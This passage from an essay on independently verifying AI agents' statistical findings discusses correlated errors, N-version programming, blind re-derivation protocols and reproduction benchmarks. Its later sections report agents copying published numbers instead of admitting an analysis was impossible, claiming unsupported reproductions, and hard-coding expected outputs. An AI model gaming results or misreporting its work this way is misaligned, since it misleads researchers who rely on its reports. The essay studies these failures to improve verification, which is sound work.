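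Their example from cryptography is closer to rerunning an agent, because one program repeats a test on one machine. The Rabin–Miller test checks whether a number is prime, and each repetition catches a non-prime at least 75% of the time. The probability that a non-prime passes k repetitions should therefore be at most 4⁻ᵏ, so 64 repetitions should meet the usual security standard of 2⁻¹²⁸. But a memory error can change the program so that it accepts every number. Gunn and colleagues put the probability of this at about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ for a computer that has no error correction and restarts once a month. After about 21 repetitions, the memory error is the larger risk, and more repetitions reduce the total risk by almost nothing. Error-correcting memory does help, because it makes the error that all the repetitions share less likely.

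All of this assumes that a failure makes the evidence worthless. If flawed runs are still slightly more likely to say yes when the claim is true, confidence falls at first and eventually rises again as more runs agree. Suppose a flawed agent says yes 95% of the time when tutoring works and 90% of the time when it doesn't. Each yes then multiplies the odds that tutoring works by about 1.056, so about 43 of them would multiply the odds by ten. A laboratory could do 43 runs, but it would have to know both percentages very accurately, which it rarely will.

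### Condorcet's theorem and its independence condition

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet described mathematically how many fallible judgments can add up to a reliable one. He considered a group that decides between two options by majority vote. If every voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently, then the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, with a probability approaching 1. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time in a group of 11 and about 98% of the time in a group of 101.

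Two runs in separate containers can't influence each other, but that doesn't make them independent in Condorcet's sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that votes can be correlated even when they don't affect each other, because voters share evidence, ways of thinking and circumstances. Reruns share the table of pupils, the model's training and the prompt.

Holding the common causes fixed restores independence. Given the same table, model and prompt, runs differ only through random sampling. But then the other condition, that each run is more likely to be right than wrong, may fail. For some tables and some models, the agent will be wrong more often than right, and adding runs will make the majority more reliably wrong. The encyclopedia describes this as a fundamental tension, because holding more fixed to make the votes independent makes it less plausible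 that voters are competent in every case.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, found something close to this pattern. They took batches of answers in which the most common answer was wrong, and estimated how much the answers would agree if each were drawn independently from the model's usual spread of answers to that question. Independent draws accounted for nearly all of the agreement in five open-weight models. For GPT-4.1, they accounted for 81–93% on science questions and 59–78% on mathematics. The samples could agree on a wrong answer without a hidden link between them because the model tended to give that answer to those questions.

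Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove a version of the theorem that allows for misleading cases, in which large groups do better than small ones but remain fallible. For example, suppose an agent is right in 90% of runs on four-fifths of its tasks and in only 10% of runs on the rest. A single run is right 74% of the time, a majority of five 79.5%, and a majority of a million 80%. Extra runs improve accuracy, but not beyond 80%, the share of tasks on which the agent is usually right.

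### When the same instrument is better than a second one

Philosophers use the term "variety-of-evidence thesis" for the idea that, other things being equal, evidence from independent lines of investigation confirms a hypothesis more than replications of similar studies do. Osimani and Landes formulate it this way in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*. The thesis is plausible because shared flaws limit what repetition can show, but it has exceptions, so a different method is not always the better check.

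The best-known ones come from Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, and from their 2003 book, *Bayesian Epistemology*. In their model, an instrument is reliable with probability r, in which case it always reports the truth. Otherwise it is a randomiser, which says yes with probability a whatever the truth. They compare two yeses from one instrument with one yes from each of two independent instruments. A single instrument gives stronger confirmation whenever

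(1 − r)(1 − a) > ½

The likelihood ratios are easy to work out if the instruments test the hypothesis directly:

| Chance that an instrument is reliable (r) | Chance that a randomiser says yes (a) | Two yeses from one instrument | One yes from each of two instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 11.7 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.4 |

If an instrument's results are random and rarely positive, it is unlikely to give two positive results. Two positive results from one instrument therefore suggest that it is reliable, and this can outweigh the advantage of using independent instruments.

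Bovens and Hartmann also found cases in which a second success lowers confidence in a hypothesis. This can happen when the tests are weak and the instrument is probably unreliable, if an unreliable instrument would give a positive result almost every time, whether or not the prediction is true. When the instrument confirms two different predictions of the hypothesis, the second confirmation mainly suggests that it confirms everything. A reader might similarly suspect that an agent finds an effect wherever it looks if it reports that tutoring improves mathematics, then attendance, then handwriting.

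Whether these exceptions apply to agents depends on how the agents go wrong. An agent that invents its numbers may behave like a randomiser, in which case getting 0.42 again on a rerun makes invention much less likely. An agent that always deletes the dropouts is biased in one direction, so its consistency is no sign of reliability. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, showed that the thesis holds again if unreliable sources are systematically biased instead of random, although complications return when sources are only partly independent. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* allows for both bias and random error. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, which leaves out systematic bias, a long run of consistent reports from one instrument never looks too good to be true. With bias included, the thesis still fails, but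 in a considerably smaller range of cases. Agents plainly do have systematic biases, so a different method is usually a better second check than a rerun.

### What reruns still catch

Reruns still remove most of the accidental errors. In the example with c = 0.1, a single run accepts 28% of false claims and rejects 9% of true ones. The majority verdict of five runs accepts 15% of false claims and rejects fewer than 1% of true ones. Most of the remaining errors come from the shared flaw, which leads to the acceptance of 10% of false claims.

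Disagreement can also be informative where agreement isn't. The flaw in the example makes every run say yes, so a single no rules it out. Four yeses and one no then have a ratio of

(0.9⁴ × 0.1) / (0.2⁴ × 0.8) ≈ 51

which lifts the probability from 0.30 to 0.96, whereas five yeses lifted it only to 0.73. The contrast is this sharp because the flaw leaves no room for exceptions. If flawed runs say yes 95% of the time, the split verdict gives 0.84 and the unanimous one 0.77. A more even split counts against the claim or leaves it open: with the original flaw, three yeses in five give 0.38, and two give 0.02.

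In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well disagreement exposes errors. They sampled 15 extra answers to each factual question and separated the errors that a model repeated every time from those that varied. They scored a method that flags answers when the samples differ in meaning. The score is the probability that the method ranks a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, so guessing would score 0.5. On science questions with one small model, the method scored 0.88 for errors that varied and 0.46 for repeated errors.

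Tan and colleagues also found that larger models made far fewer of the varying errors, but about as many repeated errors or slightly more. If this holds for today's agents, which are much stronger than the models in that test, reruns will catch a smaller share of errors as agents improve, because more of the remaining errors will repeat across runs.

New information can sometimes change a wrong answer that repeated runs agree on. *Unanimously Wrong* describes asking the medical questions again with retrieved evidence against the unanimous answer. The majority answer changed in 3% to 6% of cases where it had been right and 14% to 27% where it had been wrong, so most wrong answers remained. Merely telling the model to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous answers.

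A laboratory can also use reruns to estimate how often its agent answers yes when the data contain no relationship. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on GPT-5.2-Codex analyse 11 real datasets, 100 times each, and then versions in which they had shuffled every column to destroy any relationship. The agent answered each research question on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). A yes counted as well supported only if the average score on the real data was reliably above 50 and the scores overlapped little with those on the shuffled data. Five datasets met both conditions, although a single run could produce a yes on any of the 11.

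One of the six concerned the ratio of students to teachers in schools. The agent leaned towards yes, with an average score of 55.8, but its scores overlapped too much with those it gave to noise. Rewolinski and colleagues read the analyses of shuffled data that had ended in a strong yes. In these, the agent had misunderstood statistical significance, or had tried several tests and relied on the one with the smallest p-value. Rerunning the agent only on the real data could not have shown that it would reach a strong yes even when there was no signal.

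For the tutoring finding, the laboratory could shuffle the table and run the agent another ten times. If most of those runs also reported that tutoring works, the original agreement would be very weak evidence. But shuffling would not expose the deletion of the dropouts, because deleting them distorts the result only if they differ from the other pupils, and shuffling removes that difference. The agent would therefore pass the test despite deleting them.

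## What has to change for a second derivation to be independent

If rerunning the tutoring agent can't expose its habit of deleting the dropouts, something other than the random draws has to change. A second derivation can share at least nine components with the first, and changing each one can expose a different kind of error:

| Component that changes | An error the change can expose |
|---|---|
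| Random draws | A slip that the agent makes only in some runs |
| Prompt | A verdict that depends on the wording, such as a hint about the hoped-for result |
| Scaffold | A fault in how the software passes on tool results, such as cutting off the table after 500 rows |
| Model | A habit of one model, such as deleting the dropouts |
| Model family (related models from one developer) | A habit common to that developer's models |
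| Code | A bug in the script, such as reading booked hours instead of attended hours |
| Libraries | A fault or an unsuitable default in a statistics package |
| Data | Unusual pupils, or scores that a clerk entered wrongly |
| People | A misreading of the question by whoever wrote the prompt |

Replacing part of a derivation exposes an error only if the replacement doesn't contain the same error. A new model will write new code, but that code will probably call the same popular statistics package. If the package drops pupils with missing scores by default, as many do, both agents will analyse the same reduced table without either having chosen to drop those pupils. Using data from new pupils doesn't solve the problem either if the same agent deletes the ones who leave.

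### Machery's resampling account

Changing everything at once is expensive, so a laboratory needs a way to choose what to change. Statisticians call a factor random if the researcher treats the cases studied as a sample from a larger population, and fixed if only those cases matter. *What Is a Replication?* (Machery, 2020) defines a replication as an experiment that resamples the components the original experiment treated as random, in order to assess how reliable the original was.

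The claim that tutoring raises scores is about pupils in general, so the pupils are a random factor. The claim also doesn't mention a model or a prompt. If the data support it, any competent analyst should be able to find that out, so the model, prompt and code are random factors too, even though the laboratory drew only one of each. If the laboratory instead claims that this particular agent can find the effect unaided, the model is fixed, and replacing it would test a different claim.

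Machery also argues that the usual notion of "conceptual" replication, which tests the same hypothesis by other means, is confused, and that there is no real question whether it is better or worse than direct replication. Matarese, in *Against the Resampling Account of Replication*, replies that there are deep-rooted reasons for the distinction and that Machery offers only a misleading "semantic shift". Fletcher, Jones and Rothman (2021), in *Discussion*, find the resampling account too restrictive about what one may generalise from a replication, and otherwise not very different from existing accounts that classify replications by their function. The critics seem right that some useful changes are hard to describe as a fresh draw. For example, a regression and a randomised trial are not two samples from any obvious population of methods. The account is still useful because it requires a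 laboratory to state what its claim is supposed to hold across.

### Twenty-seven programs for one missile problem

Software engineers learned decades ago that people who work separately can still make the same mistakes. In N-version programming, separate teams write N programs from one specification, the programs run side by side, and a vote decides the output. The expected gain in reliability depends on the programs failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written this way fail independently.

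Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs that decided from radar echoes whether to launch a missile interceptor, and told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program that had already passed several million tests.

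The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of cases. If program i fails with probability pᵢ and the failures are independent, the probability that two or more programs fail on the same case is

1 − P₀ − P₁, where P₀ = Π(1 − pᵢ) and P₁ = P₀ Σ pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)

The probability that two or more programs fail on the same case is 1 − P₀ − P₁, where P₀ is the probability that none fails and P₁ is the probability that exactly one does. If the programs failed independently, the measured failure rates would give about 127 joint failures in a million cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, about 100 standard deviations above that figure, including two cases in which eight programs failed together.

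Some programmers had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when the computer rounds. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and other programmers checked for only one of these. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that different people go wrong in the same places. They didn't think the specification was to blame. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities.

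Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticised the experiment repeatedly. They argued that stricter development methods would have removed most of the faults, and that in their own experiment with six programs, only one identical pair had turned up among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the rival study had counted faults and had never tested whether failures coincided more often than chance predicts. Its 64-page specification had also dictated algorithms and data structures, which left the programmers little room to differ. And a NASA group that included one of the critics had since rejected independence as well, using 20 programs developed in much the same way as the rival study's. The reply seems to me decisive on the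 narrow question of statistical independence, though Cai, Lyu and Vouk, in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, still described the correlation of faults as a debatable topic in 2005. (Lyu was one of the critics.)

According to the reply, many of the faults behind the joint failures looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. Two agents' scripts can therefore go wrong on the same data without containing the same bug.

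In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a single program failed on about 700 cases in a million on average, and a vote among three programs failed on about 40. Given the individual failure rates, a vote among three programs that failed independently would have failed on about one. Writing the programs separately helped a great deal, but much less than independence would have, and Knight and Leveson did not conclude that the method was useless.

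### The same problem given to coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with agents instead of students. They made 69 attempts using combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. When run on a million cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with a predicted 115.

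Most of the faulty programs computed the wrong circle. The specification requires a program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, so the program needs the smallest circle that covers them. Many agents instead used the circle that passes through all three points, which can be far larger if the points form a long, flat triangle. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in most of the agent systems. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 65% of those from the same agent system failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of those from different systems.

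A vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. One bad program, which failed 10,469 times, accounted for more than half of that first average, and the other two programs in its trio could outvote it. The worst trios still failed 419 times, apparently because at least two of their members had made the circle mistake.

Ron and colleagues trace some of the other joint failures to the specification, which is unclear about how to measure one of the angles. According to Shape of Code, people often suspect that a common specification causes common mistakes, but there is no known published study that tests this. For the tutoring agents, the specification is the prompt. If it includes "compare pupils who completed tutoring with the rest", every model that follows it will leave out the dropouts.

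### How alike the errors of different models are

Researchers have measured shared errors in language models mostly with exam questions, which have known answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models that both answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer. In a set of 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if models chose randomly among the three wrong options. In another set of 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

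Sharing a developer raised the second rate by about 7 percentage points and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8, so most of the agreement was present without either. Developers' names can also mislead. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

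More accurate models agree more often simply because they are both right, and a fair measure has to allow for this. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from the formula

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. If they match on 91% instead, κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The measure that Goel and colleagues use also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model assigned to each option. They compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same trend. A stronger second model may therefore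 catch a smaller share of the first model's errors, even though it makes fewer itself.

Studies from 2026 mostly confirm that using a model from another family is a weak guarantee of independence. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models judged which of two answers was better. The errors of leading models from different providers had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), an auditor from another family shared no fewer errors with the model it checked than one from the same family did. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reports no clear effect of family after controlling for ability. *Hidden Clones* (2026), however, reports a higher correlation within families (0.67) than across them (0.53) for models that answer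 questions about images.

Changing the model is still better than rerunning it, though the gain can be small. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. Errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from two different models. By the formula for the effective number of runs, 30 answers from one model are equivalent to 1.1 independent answers, and one answer from each of 30 models to 1.7.

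The reason may be that the models learned the same conventions. Ning Liu examined science questions on which every model in a panel gave the same wrong answer, and traced each genuine case to a common convention or rule of thumb, such as reporting an energy per mole when the question called for something else. Deleting incomplete records is a similar convention in data analysis.

A majority vote among models can therefore do worse than one good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Models that answered a question wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a laboratory could learn more from the panel by looking into every dissent than by counting votes.

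A laboratory can choose its second model by measuring how much it overlaps with the first, instead of just picking one from a different developer. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software that has to be almost perfect, such as flight controls. Agents err much more often, so their joint errors are easier to count on problems with known answers. Where there are no such problems, Tieman and Markou (2026) offer a substitute in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They compress two models' replies to the same open-ended prompts, first separately and then together. If the combined file is hardly larger than a single one, the replies share a lot of structure. After corrections for length and character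 frequency, pairs of models whose replies compressed poorly together chose the same wrong answers somewhat less often on all ten tests. Panels of five models chosen this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong majority answers than equally able panels. Tieman and Markou have not yet tried the measure on agents that use tools.

Pairing a strong model with a weaker one also reduces overlap. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports a correlation of only 0.07 between leading and open-weight models. But the weaker model makes more mistakes, so its disagreement will more often be a false alarm.

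People may differ from one another more than models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. A statistician who spends a day on the tutoring table might therefore add more to the verification than several more models would.

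### A different analysis of the same patterns

Using a different method can expose an error that a different analyst using the same method would miss. In November 2023, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported in *Nature* that its automated laboratory, the A-Lab, had attempted 58 new inorganic compounds in 17 days and made 41 of them. Software chose the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and more software identified the products from their X-ray diffraction patterns, the peaks that crystals produce when they scatter X-rays.

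Early in 2024 the chemists Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and their colleagues re-examined the published patterns and concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. One of their main objections was that many of the products were disordered compounds that chemists already knew. The A-Lab's targets were ordered crystals, in which each metal has its own positions. In a disordered crystal, two metals are scattered at random over the same positions, and the pattern can look almost identical to that of an ordered crystal, except that some weak peaks are missing. The Berkeley group conceded that a person could analyse the patterns better than its software had, but defended its main result. The group has since corrected the paper.

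If the robots had repeated every synthesis ten times, they would probably have made the same powders, and the software would have given them the same labels. The critics used only the existing data and considered a structure that the automated analysis had left out.

The tutoring study might allow something similar. Suppose the schools had more applicants than tutoring places and drew lots. An analyst could compare everyone who won a place with everyone who lost, including winners who later dropped out. Because the draw decided who was offered a place, the comparison would also avoid the bias that arises when families choose tutoring for themselves.

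### When the second agent already knows the answer

Even a different model with a different method adds little evidence if it takes its answer from the first result. It might get that result from its training data, an online source, or the first agent's report. Suppose an independent yes has a likelihood ratio of 4.5, as in the earlier example. If there is a 50% chance that the second agent repeats the first one's yes, the ratio falls to about 1.6.

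Bertran and colleagues chose their three datasets partly because models can recall published findings, as some of their pilot runs did with the soccer study. That study is so well known that models have very likely read about it. The programming trial was probably too recent to appear in the training data, and the question about television news and voters carried little risk of recall. For the programming trial, they also reversed the original hypothesis. Asking whether tutoring lowers scores is a similarly simple precaution, since an agent that recites a remembered conclusion may then give a verdict that doesn't fit the question.

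A laboratory can test for memory more directly by changing the answer. It could subtract 0.42 standard deviations from every tutored pupil's final score and give the altered table to a fresh copy of the second agent. An agent that analyses the table should report an effect about 0.42 lower than the one reported for the true table. If it reports 0.42 again, it is repeating something it has read.

The first report's influence on the second agent is easier to prevent, but people introduce it without noticing. The prompt "Please confirm that the effect is about 0.42" gives away the answer. So does a data file named "tutoring_positive_final", or a folder that still contains the first agent's charts.

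### A blind procedure

For the tutoring finding, a blind re-derivation could go as follows.

1. Someone writes a specification that states the question, the quantity to estimate, the data and the form of the answer. It leaves out the result, the expected direction and the first agent's method. It might ask for the average effect on all pupils who started tutoring. That makes clear that the dropouts count, which is part of the question, but leaves open how to deal with their missing scores. A colleague who hasn't seen the 0.42 then reads the specification for hints and ambiguities.

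2. The laboratory picks a second agent with a model from another family, preferably one whose errors overlap little with the first model's on problems with known answers. A different scaffold and a different statistics package remove two more common causes.

3. The second agent starts in an empty workspace with the original data and the specification. It gets the raw table, because the first agent's cleaned version may already lack the dropouts. The laboratory installs the software in advance and switches off web access, or restricts it to technical documentation.

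4. If the agent asks what the specification means, a person answers in writing without consulting the first analysis. Knight and Leveson handled their students' questions by email for this reason, and if a question revealed a general flaw in the specification, they sent the answer to everyone.

5. The agent writes all its code from scratch. *ReScience C*, a journal that Nicolas Rougier and Konrad Hinsen founded in 2015, works on this principle. It publishes attempts to replicate published computations with independently written, open-source software. New code can reveal a bug in the original program, though it will still inherit a flaw in the published method if the programmer follows that method closely.

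6. Before anyone compares the answers, the laboratory stores the second agent's code, trace and result, deposits a hash of them, and writes down how close the two estimates must be to count as agreement. Otherwise it would be tempting to send the agent back to "fix" a result of 0.25 and to accept 0.41 without a second look.

7. Someone reads the second trace for signs of a leak, such as a search for the first report or an estimate that appears before any analysis has run. Only then does the laboratory open both results and compare them.

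A script or a person can make that last comparison more safely than a third model. Goel and colleagues asked models to mark other models' answers without an answer key, and the markers favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate than the smaller Qwen model. A model from the same family as the tutoring agent might likewise fail to flag deleting the dropouts as an error.

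## How reliably agents reproduce results that are already known

A second agent that re-derives the tutoring finding can also make errors. It may miss the 0.42 because it installed the wrong package, or return 0.42 because it found the number in the first agent's report. A laboratory can test a replicating agent by giving it results whose status people already know and counting its errors, much as it would check a new thermometer against known temperatures.

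In a false failure, the agent reports that a correct result does not reproduce. In a false confirmation, it reports that an incorrect result does. If the agent confirms a share s of correct results and a share f of incorrect ones, its confirmation of a new result has a likelihood ratio of

s / f

A high s is not enough, because an agent that confirmed every claim would have s = 1 and f = 1, and its verdict would carry no information.

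Both rates depend on whether the agent runs the authors' code, writes new code from the paper's description, or judges if the result is sound.

### Running the authors' code

CORE-Bench, a fixed set of tasks for comparing agents, gives an agent the code and data behind a published paper and asks it questions about the output. When the benchmark came out in 2024, the best agent solved about a fifth of the tasks at the hardest level. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that on a corrected version of the tasks, the top agent now scores 100% and the next four score 97.4%. Part of the improvement came from better scaffolds. With the same model, GPT-5.4, OpenAI's Codex scaffold scored about 44 percentage points higher than the scaffold built for the benchmark. Grading errors also caused some of the earlier recorded failures.

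Near-perfect scores can overstate agents' ability to reproduce results, though. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code on the 28 social science papers in CORE-Bench. Both agents got every task right when titles and authors' names were visible, but with the names removed, Claude Code got 88.9% and Codex 76.5%. Some of the perfect score may therefore have come from recognising the paper.

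For their main test, Alizadeh and colleagues built a new set of 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. They ran the papers' code by hand three times and kept only results that were identical each time. They also included ten impossible tasks, where data or code was missing and the correct answer was to report that. Each agent attempted every task three times.

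| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks answered correctly | 93.4% | 62.1% |
| Papers with every task correct | 78.0% | 35.8% |
| Tasks with no answer at all | 0% | 17.8% |
| Impossible tasks recognised, without the published paper | 100% | 100% |
| Impossible tasks recognised, with the published paper | 63.3% | 90.0% |

When Codex produced an answer, it was wrong about a quarter of the time. Wrong numbers are worse than crashes for someone verifying a claim, because they are harder to notice and can be mistaken for findings.

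The last two rows concern false confirmation. When the agents could read the paper, they sometimes copied the published number instead of reporting that the analysis couldn't be run. Claude Code did this in 11 of its 30 attempts at these impossible tasks. Its overall score still rose from 93.4% to 94.5%, because the paper helped with the other 211 tasks and the impossible ones made up less than 5% of the total. Anyone who looked only at the overall score would have concluded that supplying the paper improves the check.

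Judged by the likelihood ratio, however, the agent does better without the paper. With the paper, Claude Code confirmed about 96% of the reproducible results and 37% of the impossible ones, a ratio of about 2.6. Without it, the agent confirmed about 93% of the reproducible results and none of the impossible ones. Hiding the published number added a few false failures but removed every false confirmation in the sample. The sample is small, and a missing dataset is only one way for a result to fail, but this is a good argument for hiding the published number from the second agent.

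The wording of the prompt also affected how often agents recognised impossible tasks. In another test, the prompt told them to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and pick the results closest to the published ones. Codex recognised only 60% of the impossible tasks and Claude Code 70%. A supervisor could easily write such an instruction in good faith to request a robustness check.

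Agents can now run most supplied code unaided, so researchers can check a whole literature. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) applied an automated workflow to 4,452 replication packages, the bundles of code and data that accompany articles in five leading economics journals. The workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices (78%).

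A discrepancy can be as minor as a rounding slip in an appendix table, so the 78% figure doesn't mean that 78% of these articles are wrong. Even a low rate of false alarms could produce the whole figure, because each article reports many numbers. Suppose an article and its appendix report 300 numbers, all correct, and the workflow wrongly flags each one with a probability of 0.5%. If these errors are independent, the workflow will flag at least one number in 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or 78%, of such articles. The 300 and the 0.5% are hypothetical, and many of the discrepancies the workflow found are surely genuine, but the 78% can't be interpreted without the false-alarm rate per number.

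Schwartz and colleagues also tested how fragile the estimates were by having the workflow remove small amounts of data and recalculate the estimates for 1,908 articles. In 963 of them, dropping a single unit changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. This count also needs careful interpretation, because an estimate close to zero can double without changing anyone's conclusion.

### Writing the code from the paper

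If the original code is unavailable, or the laboratory wants a check unaffected by bugs in that code, the agent has to work from the paper. Agents succeed much less often this way, and it is harder to tell what caused a failure.

In *ReplicationBench*, Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested how reliably agents could reproduce the results of 20 astrophysics papers. They divided the papers into 111 tasks, most of them written by an author of the original paper, and masked the numbers that would reveal the answers. One of the easiest tasks was to count the stars in a catalogue that meet four conditions. One of the hardest, which might take an expert several weeks, was to rebuild a program that calculates gravitational forces and measure its error. An agent got credit for a task only if every number in its answer fell within a tolerance set by the paper's authors. The best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet,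 averaged 22%.

That model is now old, but its repeated attempts are still informative. Each agent tried every paper three times, and the best attempt scored much higher than the average, so many of the false failures were accidents that another attempt would have avoided. Repeated attempts are less helpful to a laboratory checking a new claim. Ye and colleagues could pick out the best attempt because they had the answers, but the laboratory would have three different numbers and no known answer to compare them with.

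The more recent *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests reproduction with both supplied code and newly written code. It uses 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and one number from each that supports the paper's central claim. An agent succeeded if it obtained that number, within a tolerance, from an experiment it had run itself. Each of four agents attempted every paper once.

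| What the paper's authors released | What the agent had to do | Success rate of the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | Run or evaluate the model | 41% |
| Code and data | Train the model first | 27% |
| Data only | Write the code as well | 15% |

The 41% is far below the near-perfect scores on CORE-Bench, even though the agents had the authors' code in both cases. Several differences may explain the gap. The agents in *RECLAIM* had to build the software environment themselves, usually on different hardware from the authors'. Three of the four ran on open-weight models and the other on Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, because Claude, GPT and Gemini would have cost too much. CORE-Bench also left out papers that didn't reproduce, whereas *RECLAIM* included papers without first confirming that their results could be reproduced.

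That last choice makes the test more realistic but its failures harder to interpret. In 76 of the 400 runs, the agent ran the experiment faithfully but got a number outside the tolerance. No person had tried to reproduce the papers on the same machines, so these might be false failures, ordinary variation between training runs, or correct reports that the published number is wrong.

Salunkhe and colleagues could say more about false claims of success. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, audited the logs and traced each reported number to the computation behind it. The agents claimed 128 reproductions, and the auditor confirmed 73. One agent, based on MiniMax-M2.7, claimed 43, but the auditor confirmed only 10 of its runs, so at least 33 of its claims had too little behind them. The agent based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash erred in the other direction, claiming 19 successes when the auditor found 27.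 (The auditor isn't infallible either. Its verdicts on success matched those of human graders with an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement.)

An unsupported claim of success would mislead a laboratory in the same way as a false confirmation, even if the original paper is right, because the laboratory would count evidence that doesn't exist.

In unsuccessful runs, the agents also gave up early, using on average 29% of the computing time available to them. The most common mistake, in 63 runs, was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Successful agents that had to rebuild a method usually tested a component against a published number before running the full experiment. This is sensible practice, but it requires published numbers.

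Training may make agents better at reproducing known results. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small model, Faraday, specifically to replicate papers, with Codex as its programming tool. They made 310 tasks, each by removing one results figure from a paper. The agent had 60 minutes and a seventh of a GPU to recreate the figure, on a smaller scale if necessary. Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of machine-learning tasks and on 60% of tasks from scientific fields it was not trained on.

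Those percentages compare agents with one another and are not the share of figures that Faraday reproduced. The score is an average of five marks from an AI judge, for the match with the original figure, support for the paper's claim, faithfulness to the experiment, use of computing time, and integrity, so an agent could score well with a figure that doesn't match. How Faraday worked matters more for verification than its score. It tended to implement the mechanism described in the paper, whereas the other agents more often hard-coded the expected output or took shortcuts that made their results look better. If that difference holds up, training could reduce false confirmations as well as false failures.

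In *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, a coding agent works through a list of targets and can't finish until its workspace contains evidence for each. In 12 runs on four papers, it matched all 158 targets. But the agent had written the list itself, so its perfect score is weaker evidence than 41% on a list that someone else fixed in advance. Repeated runs also divided the same paper into different targets, and some came closer to the paper's numbers than others.

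### Judging whether a result is sound

An agent can reproduce every number in a paper without noticing that the paper is wrong. *REPRO-BENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) mentions a study of housing discrimination in which the code gave the value zero to people recorded as either white or "other". When reviewers corrected the error, the main findings changed significantly.

Hu and colleagues tested whether agents could judge how well a paper's findings reproduce. They collected 112 social science papers that experts had already re-examined. The agent received each paper, its code and data, and a list of its main findings, then scored the paper from 1 (the main findings don't reproduce) to 4 (they reproduce fully). The best of three existing agents matched the experts on 21.4% of the papers, below the 25% expected from random guessing. After Hu and colleagues gave that agent extra instructions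 based on common mistakes, it reached 36.6%. But a program that always answered 4 would have matched the experts on 43%, because 48 of the 112 papers deserved a 4.

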